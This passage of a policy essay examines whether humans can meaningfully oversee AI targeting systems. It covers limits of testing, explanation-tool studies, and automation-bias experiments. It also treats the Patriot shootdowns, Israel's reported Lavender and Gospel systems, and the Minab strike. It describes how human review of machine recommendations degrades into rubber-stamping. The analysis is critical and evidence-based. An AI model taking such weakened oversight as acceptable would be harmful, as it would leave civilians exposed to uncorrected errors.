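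People can control something without being able to explain it, as the objection says, but its comparisons are weaker than they look. According to *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, commanders understand conventional weapons well enough to predict what they will do. Boothby points out that when a person makes a mistake, others can identify it, understand it and learn from it, which may not be possible with AI, or not soon enough. A commander can also guess what will confuse a sentry, such as fog or a civilian in a camouflage jacket, but would be unlikely to guess that a classifier relies on gravel. The dog is the closest comparison, but handlers give it one narrow task, and a false alert normally leads to a search rather than an explosion.

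For the objection to succeed, testing would have to provide at least the following:

- Error rates for each relevant group, place and type of object, with an acceptable limit on the worst of them.
- Results from unfamiliar scenes, weather and sensors, using the kinds of data and tasks the weapon will have in service.
- Evidence that irrelevant changes make no difference, for instance by comparing the same lorry when clean and when muddy, and by running Shaya's test with the vehicle removed.
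- Results for the exact version in use, with new tests whenever developers retrain it.
- Evidence that the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed.

Several of these follow from the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe, and Boothby asks for realistic data and the warning.

The amount of testing needed grows quickly as the conditions multiply and the acceptable error rate falls. If testers find no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. They would therefore need 300 trials without an error to support a limit of 1 per cent. Doing this for each of 20 types of civilian vehicle in three kinds of weather would take 18,000 trials, and a limit of 0.1 per cent would take 180,000. Pictures of one lorry from slightly different angles would not count as independent trials, because they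 are nearly identical. Armed forces could perhaps run enough trials for lorries, but they would find it very difficult to collect thousands of realistic examples of people surrendering.

Testers also have to think of the right conditions. Spazian and colleagues warn that testing cannot necessarily cover every problem a complex system may meet in a complex environment, and an enemy will try to create new ones. Tested reliability may well be enough for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, where few things could be mistaken for a missile. It is much less convincing for a weapon that looks for fighters in a town.

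A law could instead require that people be able to explain a weapon's behaviour. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* says that such a requirement would prohibit systems that work in certain ways and give weapons reviewers something to check. How many weapons this would rule out depends on what counts as an explanation and whether existing tools can produce one.

### What explanation tools reveal

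A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. One method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for "tank" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. Other tools measure how strongly a named feature, such as stripes, affects the output, or find the training images that influenced it most. Developers often display confidence scores, which give no reasons but are also meant to help people decide when to trust the system.

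Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation tools reveal a shortcut that nobody has been told about. They planted shortcuts in training images, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of one age group or a blurred background, and checked that the resulting models relied on the shortcuts. If people knew what to look for, some tools could find a visible shortcut such as the tag. The tools were much less effective with the blur, and some falsely suggested that a sound model relied on a shortcut.

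The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was fit for use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. None of the three tools helped people who had not been warned about a shortcut, but *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate the tools and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), almost all research in the field fails to check whether people benefit from such tools.

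With an autonomous weapon, explanation tools mainly help developers before launch or investigators after a strike. With a decision-support system, an analyst can also read an explanation before accepting a recommendation. The analyst then needs what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

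The newest experiment suggests that explanations do little to improve this ability. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs and written specifications. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from each source separately, and some saw explanations in plain language. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the two sources agreed, even though agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Seeing the sources disagree did not affect their decisions.

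The explanations improved accuracy, but mainly because participants followed the advice more often. If advice is right three times in four, someone who often ignores it can improve their results by always following it, without spotting any of its errors. Similarly, an analyst who sees that a camera and a radar both indicate a military lorry could become more willing to accept the identification without getting better at spotting mistakes, if the systems interpreting the two sensors were trained on the same mislabelled examples.

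Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used a task somewhat closer to military work. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 of the alerts and wrong about six. One group got no explanations, a second could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot for them.

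| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who agreed with every alert would have been right 70 per cent of the time, and the groups with explanations did little better. They also gave up correct judgements much more often. Each group had only 19 people, and they were not drone operators under fire, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the armed forces.

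A common proposal is to let software handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a human. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions for which a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong and needed correcting, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

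*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research which found that explanations reduce blind acceptance of advice if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Recent footage of a lorry unloading fruit at a market would meet this condition, but a saliency map that highlights the lorry's canvas cover does not, because the analyst still has to find out who is using the lorry.

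## Can a human reviewer catch a biased system's mistakes?

Automation bias can cause an analyst who checks a targeting system's recommendations to make two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong output, such as by approving the strike on the fruit lorry. An error of omission is missing something because the machine gave no warning. If the software lists no civilians near a target, for example, the analyst may never look for the family in the next building. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributes both errors to people using a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking carefully for information themselves.

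Nearly all the evidence concerns people who receive advice and then decide, so it applies most directly to decision-support systems. It applies to autonomous weapons only if a person must approve an attack or has time to stop it.

### The flight simulator

The best-known experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned them that the computer could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

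Skitka gives the detailed results in *Automation*, her report to NASA on this work. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of them. Those with the computer also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the computer's accuracy, guessing about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

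In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better across all 100 events, averaging 89 correct responses compared with 84 for students without it. According to the paper's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that was true when the aid failed, not overall. A machine can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at noticing its mistakes. That trade-off may be acceptable on a simulated flight, but a reviewer of strikes is there specifically to catch the mistakes.

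The students had only ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake, so professionals might have done better. However, Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another simulation, in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire to trained pilots. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, although they knew of five other indicators they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

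How to prevent automation bias depends on why people follow the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Making an analyst open the latest drone footage could help with the weak kind. It would do much less for an analyst who sees crates of fruit in the footage and assumes the software knows something she doesn't.

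### What makes people defer

Workload is one cause. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people monitor machines less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts do this as well as novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. An analyst who is also answering messages and directing a drone is in much the same position as the students with the joystick.

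A good record can also make people less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem when errors cluster, because an analyst might spend three months in a province where the software is nearly always right, then move to one where it often mistakes farm lorries for army trucks, and still trust it as much as before.

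The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

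People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion. They did so about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter times and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much the time mattered. Some of the changes corrected wrong answers. On average, participants had got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would produce 2.5, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement to the suggestion.

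There is less evidence about the effect of rank. Skitka suggests, according to Aviation Today, that people treat computers as authority figures and make less effort when they share a task with a machine, as they do in a group. Neither her flight experiment nor the aircraft survey tested what happens when a junior officer reviews the output of a system that a general has endorsed. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who then approves a wrong target may be following procedure rather than acting from bias.

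### Random advice about whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to make simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight overhead images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which group it contained. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. It actually agreed or disagreed with them at random.

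Holbrook and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot disagrees with them at random, first with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent of the time online. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. Random disagreement lowered accuracy this much because participants' first answers were usually right. If someone is right 65 per cent of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random will be wrong in 65 per cent of those disagreements.

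Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. They were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians, when changing it meant switching towards killing. The more intelligent they thought the robot was, the more they deferred to it, which suggests that they believed it was competent and were not merely obeying it. They never found out whether any answer was right, so they had no good way to discover that the robot's advice was worthless. Soldiers can be in a similar position if nobody visits the site of a strike.

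Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The participants were under little stress, and they could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people treat advice they cannot check, but weaker evidence of how an analyst who can replay the footage would treat it.

### Reviewers can pick up the bias

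Random errors are also a poor model of a biased system, which keeps making the same kind of mistake. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied this kind of mistake with an invented medical task. Participants were shown grids of dark and light squares, described as tissue samples, and diagnosed a disease according to which colour was more common. Some received advice, supposedly from an AI, that was right for most types of sample but always wrong for those with 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light squares. People could see the correct answer in these samples fairly easily if they looked.

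In an experiment with 199 people, those advised by a biased AI misjudged 35 per cent of the problem samples, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone. Their errors increased the longer they used the AI. When everyone then worked without it, the people who had used it still misjudged 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the others. The former users also tended to follow the AI's bias on evenly split samples, a kind they had not seen while using it.

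In a further experiment with 197 people, one group's error rate fell only from 37 to 33 per cent when the AI's advice stopped. A second group did the task alone first and misjudged only 7 per cent of the problem samples, but their error rate rose to 37 per cent once they had the AI, so being able to do the task unaided did not protect them. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but this did not protect them either.

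A person assigned to catch a targeting system's errors may gradually learn to make the same errors. An analyst who has approved hundreds of canvas-covered lorries as targets may start to see canvas as a sign of an army truck, and keep doing so after engineers have corrected the software.

The experiment can't show how long this would last, because people started working alone soon after the AI's advice ended. It also used an imaginary disease, and an army analyst would have more training and much more at stake. But other research offers some support. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, in several kinds of task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a case study of clinicians who unintentionally changed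 how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. It also found that warning people about AI errors makes them less likely to acquire the bias.

### Do trained people do better?

The best evidence that military trainees are less likely than civilians to follow an AI's mistakes comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where people could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to an incorrect AI suggestion in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2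 per cent for civilians.

The cadets also responded more sensibly to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

It is less clear that military training was the reason. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets made only 20 of these errors in total. They also looked at just ten pictures in a quiet survey with no other work to do, while real targeting staff would be busier and might see thousands of recommendations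 from the same system.

Knowledge of AI may help too, although a little of it seems to have the opposite effect. In the nine-country survey, people with the least AI background changed their answers after an algorithm's suggestion about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background also made better use of the algorithm. About half of the changes made by those with the least background were corrections, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

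People can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that this happened in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians', far more often than automation bias did. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only cases where the AI contradicted someone's first answer, but their civilian total of 1,592 trials is about what they would get by counting every easy round with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, 45 per cent of them with an AI). If so, a person who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice. The same method would also miss some deference, because someone who had already given the same wrong answer as the AI could not switch to it.

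Even if algorithm aversion is less common than these figures suggest, it can be as dangerous as trusting software too much. An analyst who ignores a correct warning that a building is a school can cause the same deaths as one who accepts a false report that it is a barracks. Training people simply to distrust software would therefore be a mistake.

Some people also say they would not defer to a machine on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, participants often doubted that an AI adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. This is only partly reassuring, because the pilots who shut down their engines also described a more careful procedure than the one they had followed.

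### Two districts

A made-up example shows how much depends on which mistakes a reviewer catches. Suppose a system records 100,000 vehicle sightings in each of two districts, and 2 per cent of the sightings in each district are of military vehicles. The system flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles in both districts. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles in district A and 3 per cent in district B, where many farmers drive old army lorries.

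The system classifies 97.8 per cent of the sightings correctly. Software that never flagged anything would do slightly better, at 98 per cent, because nearly all the vehicles are civilian. 3,920 of the system's 7,520 flags are false.

| | District A | District B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| False flags | 980 | 2,940 | 3,920 |
| False flags approved if the reviewer rejects 80% in both districts | 196 | 588 | 784 |
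| False flags approved if the reviewer rejects 80% in A but 20% in B | 196 | 2,352 | 2,548 |

A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the false flags would remove most of the danger, but 784 false flags would still get through. That rate is fairly optimistic, since Skitka's students rejected only about a third of the wrong instructions. It also assumes that the reviewer does equally well in both districts.

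If she also thinks that the old army lorries look military, and rejects only 20 per cent of the false flags in district B, the total number of false flags she approves more than triples, to 2,548. Even if she approves every correct flag, more than half of the vehicles she approves in district B would be civilian. Her review also makes the system's bias worse. A civilian vehicle in B is three times as likely as one in A to be wrongly flagged, and twelve times as likely to be both wrongly flagged and then approved.

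A second reviewer would help only if they made different mistakes from the first. If the first reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the false flags in both districts and the second independently rejects 80 per cent of the rest, about 157 remain. But if both have the same training, look at the same overhead image and have the same idea of what an army lorry looks like, the second review may add almost nothing.

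The reviewers would never see the 400 military vehicles that the system missed. In this case, the main effect is that the army misses some targets. Omissions are worse in software that counts civilians near a target, because a strike might kill the people it overlooks. A reviewer who checks only what the software has listed can't correct these omissions.

### What a reviewer needs

To identify and reject the mistaken flags in district B, a reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the system or depend on the same clues. A closer look at the lorry's shape would not help much, because its shape caused the mistake, but footage of where it goes could. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies. Kahn and colleagues cite it for the finding that the most effective designs get people to think critically about a system's outputs and verify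 them independently. The reviewer also has to use the evidence. Vicente and Matute's participants often followed the AI even when they had the right answer in front of them.

At 20 seconds per flag, about as long as Israeli officers reportedly spent approving some targets in Gaza, one person could review all 7,520 flags in 42 hours. Checking the evidence for ten minutes per flag would take 1,253 hours. If the flags arrived over a week, the faster review would occupy one person for six hours a day, while the slower one would need about 22 people working eight hours every day. An army that bought the system to save staff might not want to assign that many people.

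If the army knew district B was the problem, it could spend ten minutes on each flag there and 20 seconds on each flag in district A. This would take about 805 hours, roughly a third less. If the bias were hidden, nobody would know where to spend the extra time. More time also helps little without better evidence, because a reviewer can study the same misleading picture for ten minutes and still reach the wrong conclusion.

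Finally, the reviewer must have the authority to refuse, or her oversight is only nominal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control a system meaningfully. But a reviewer without automation bias can also lose that ability if her superiors expect her to approve nearly everything.

In the example, a reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the false flags turns down 3,136 of the 7,520 flags, or about two in every five. A commander who has read that the system is 97.8 per cent accurate may see her as obstructive or incompetent. He will probably hear if she rejects a real military vehicle that later attacks his troops, but he may never learn that she spared a farmer. Unless he understands why so many flags are false, he has good reason to replace her with somebody who approves more of them.

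## What do real conflicts show about human oversight?

Unlike participants in experiments, people in wars face the fear of being killed and commanders demanding more targets. The evidence about what they did is much messier, though. Official inquiries reconstructed how American Patriot missiles shot down allied aircraft in 2003, but most of what is known about Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza comes from unnamed officers, and the army denies important parts of their account.

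### The Tornado and the Patriot

The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly and shows them to its operators as symbols. In one mode the operators authorise each launch, and in another the system can fire unless they stop it. It is an autonomous weapon in both modes on the GGE chair's reading, which is based on what a system can do.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight towards them. Their equipment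 sent the object an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

The inquiry found several faults behind that decision. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery could also have queried the aircraft with a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

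The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire, and nothing in the British summary suggests that they had to. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been hard for people who believed a missile was about to hit them, especially since the silent transponder seemed to confirm what the computer showed.

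US Central Command also found that the crew had followed the rules. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British inquiry listed the rules among the causes, because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

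People had programmed the classification criteria, so the incident is not evidence about machine learning. The error was still systematic, because any friendly aircraft that descended in a similar way without a working transponder would have been in the same danger. Someone could have noticed this before the war by comparing the criteria with the planned flight paths.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation blamed errors by operators, including those at two Patriot batteries. White's father, who had flown in combat, said he did not hold the operators personally responsible.

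The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, focused more on the operators' system. The Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The military's encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

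The board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, counting eight of the nine engagements as successful and the ninth as probably successful. The automation therefore worked well against the threat it was designed for, but badly when many friendly aircraft were flying.

### How the operators' job shrank

According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly to counter ballistic missiles over the previous 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

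Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, see this as part of a much longer trend. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and studied shootdowns involving four of them. They argue that as software took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them. A supervisor has little to do while the system works, but has to recognise a failure within seconds, without the knowledge that comes from regular hands-on work.

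Confidence in the Patriot seems to have made this worse. Bode and Watts cite research by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who found that the army had reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. A 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision to fire at the Tornado. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system of this kind uses lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. In Hawley's view, the army could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

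Bode and Watts conclude that human control over air defence has become meaningless in some situations, and that states have gradually come to accept this as normal. Their case studies support the first claim fairly well for the incidents they cover. But Bode and Watts chose incidents that ended in disaster, so the studies can't show how often an operator noticed a mistake and held fire.

People can also cause a disaster by ignoring correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending, and a senior officer who could have checked did not. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker.

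In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. It is unclear how much automation contributed. Iran said an operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, the operator was fully in the loop, but by Iran's account he had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors.

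More oversight can also make a weapon less effective. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from an air force controller before firing. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to request it.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender and the Gospel (also known as Habsora) are decision-support systems. Lavender proposes people as targets, and the Gospel proposes buildings. The original +972 report, *‘Lavender’*, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and no public inquiry has tested its account.

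About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of the system. Officers were essentially told to treat its selections of junior militants as orders, and did not have to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen someone.

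One officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

This check could catch a mistake only when the person Lavender had marked was a woman. Lavender also sometimes marked a man because he had the same name as a militant, worked in civil defence or used a phone that a militant had given away. A reviewer who listened for a male voice would approve all of these. If the officers' account is right, the human check made the errors more uneven between men and women, because it removed the women marked by mistake and left the men.

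The accuracy test had similar limits. A sample of 300 names would measure an overall accuracy of 90 per cent to within three or four percentage points. But it would contain only about 30 errors, too few to show reliably whether rescue workers or militants' relatives were at greater risk of being wrongly listed. The result would also apply only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army, under pressure from superiors, attacked people with lower scores. Those names would presumably be wrong more often, so the 10 per cent error rate may not apply to later lists.

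The number of targets does not by itself explain the 20-second checks. B. said he handled "dozens" a day, and even sixty checks of that length would take only 20 minutes. He may well have had other work, but on his account he kept the checks short because of a decision about how much time junior targets deserved. Another officer defended the short checks on the same grounds, saying it was not worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant.

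The army disputes this. It told +972 that such systems are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It denied having a kill list like the one the officers described. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the army told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database and that the army uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army may have written rules that require a proper review and still tolerate a much shorter one. Outsiders would need the review records to know whether that happened.

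The army has been more open about the Gospel. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the army's claim that the system helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By then Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in about two months. According to a Guardian report reproduced by OODA Loop, officials compared the system's production of targets to a factory. But speed alone does not show that reviewers failed. The 20-second figure and the 10 per cent error rate concern Lavender, so they can't be applied to the Gospel.

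### Iran and Ukraine

Press reports have linked American strikes in the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, to the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting. The best-documented failure is the strike on the primary school in Minab. Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry suggests that an outdated database entry led to the strike, and it is unclear whether AI played any part in choosing the target.

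If that account is right, a reviewer who checked a recommendation against the same database would have found that they matched, and might have felt more confident. Recent pictures of the site could have revealed the mistake. Public accounts do not establish what the people who approved the strike looked at, how long they had or whether anyone objected, so the Minab strike is better evidence about bad data than about automation bias.

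In Ukraine, the question is how many decisions software makes in drones with terminal guidance once jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Even a drone that only follows a vehicle its pilot has marked can attack the wrong one if the software loses the vehicle behind trees and picks up a different one on the other side. By then the pilot may have lost the video feed and any way to stop the attack.

Some drones may also be able to search for their own targets, but neither a manufacturer's description nor a video of a successful strike establishes how soldiers use them. A viewer can't tell from a video whether a pilot marked the target first. The public doesn't know how often either side lets drones choose their own targets, and no public inquiry into a mistaken strike by such a drone has been as detailed as the one into the Tornado. The war shows why armies want weapons that can continue without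 a link to a pilot, but there is little evidence so far about how often such weapons hit the wrong people.

### What do these cases prove?

| Case | Time for the decision | Could the person refuse? | Likely source of the error | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Yes, but training and the apparent danger discouraged it | Broad criteria, failed IFF, training and rules | Official inquiries |
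| Lavender | About 20 seconds | Reportedly expected to treat the output as an order | Software errors and permissive policy | Unnamed officers; the army denies key parts |
| Minab school | Not established | Not established | Reportedly an outdated record | Press account of an unpublished inquiry |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Varies | Before the link is lost, but perhaps not after | No well-documented case | Little public evidence on errors |

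The reported failure of human oversight in Gaza shows that requiring a person to approve every target is not enough, but it does not by itself show that weapons without that requirement would do worse. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that if oversight failed with a person approving every target, it will certainly fail when nobody does. But if a reviewer approves everything, removing her would not change the number of wrong strikes.

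The argument is stronger if it is about what the reviewer could have done under better rules. The army could have told its officers to spend ten minutes on each name and look for evidence that did not come from Lavender. After an autonomous weapon is launched, there is no reviewer who could be given that order. According to +972's sources, approval also still required examining the expected civilian harm at a particular house. The user of an autonomous weapon would have to estimate that harm in advance for every place the weapon might strike.

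Lavender was also used for a far harder task than recognising the signal of a military radar, which was to infer from phones and contacts whether someone belonged to an armed group. Poor results on that task are weak evidence about how well a weapon can recognise a radar. The Patriot is a closer comparison for many autonomous weapons because it classifies objects from sensor data in real time. In the Tornado's case, a fully automatic Patriot would probably have fired as well, since the system had already classified the aircraft as a missile. The crew could have done better only with more information or by waiting.

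The opposing view is that permissive rules caused most of the harm in Gaza. Opinio Juris argues that tools like these are not necessarily immoral and could be a useful starting point if enough analysts examined each recommendation. +972's sources described decisions that did not require AI. Two said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and others said it preferred to attack such people at home, usually at night, with unguided bombs.

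Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on people from a list that is 90 per cent accurate, and each strike kills five civilians besides the target. The ten strikes on wrongly listed people kill 60 civilians, including the targets, and the other 90 strikes kill 450. Removing the ten wrong names would prevent only 60 of the 510 civilian deaths. If the officers described the rules correctly, better software alone would not have removed most of the danger to civilians.

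But the harm the rules caused also depended on the software. According to +972, the army had previously listed a few dozen senior operatives as human targets, and investigating each one took a long time. Once it decided to target every operative in Hamas's military wing, it concluded that it needed automated tools. Without them, the same permissive rules would probably have produced a much shorter list, and most of the 450 deaths in the example might not have happened. The blame is therefore hard to divide neatly between policy and software, because each increased the harm the other could do.

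An essay in War on the Rocks objects to human control as a general remedy because a person in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well. It gives the example of a ship defending itself against attacks that arrive faster than people can react. The Patriot's record against ballistic missiles supports this argument, as does Hawley's complaint about the later authorisation rule. But the argument is a poor defence of 20-second approvals in Gaza, where the people on the list were usually at home and no incoming missile forced the officers to hurry.

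For biased systems, the most worrying part of the +972 account is that the army reportedly stopped requiring checks on Lavender after it got a good average test result, when those checks could have shown where the errors fell. An army could make the same mistake with an autonomous weapon by using a good average score to justify a larger search area or a longer flight. Its commanders would then have even fewer chances to discover which groups had error rates above the average.

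## When a biased system causes a wrongful attack, what does the law say and who answers?

No rule of IHL mentions bias, so in their 2025 SIPRI report Laura Bruun and Marta Bo examine how a biased system could lead its users to break existing rules. A system that mistakes civilians for fighters mainly causes problems under the principle of distinction, while one that overlooks civilians mainly causes problems under the principle of proportionality. In both cases, users may also have failed to take the required precautions, and a court could find this without proof that anyone intended harm.

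### What bias does to each rule

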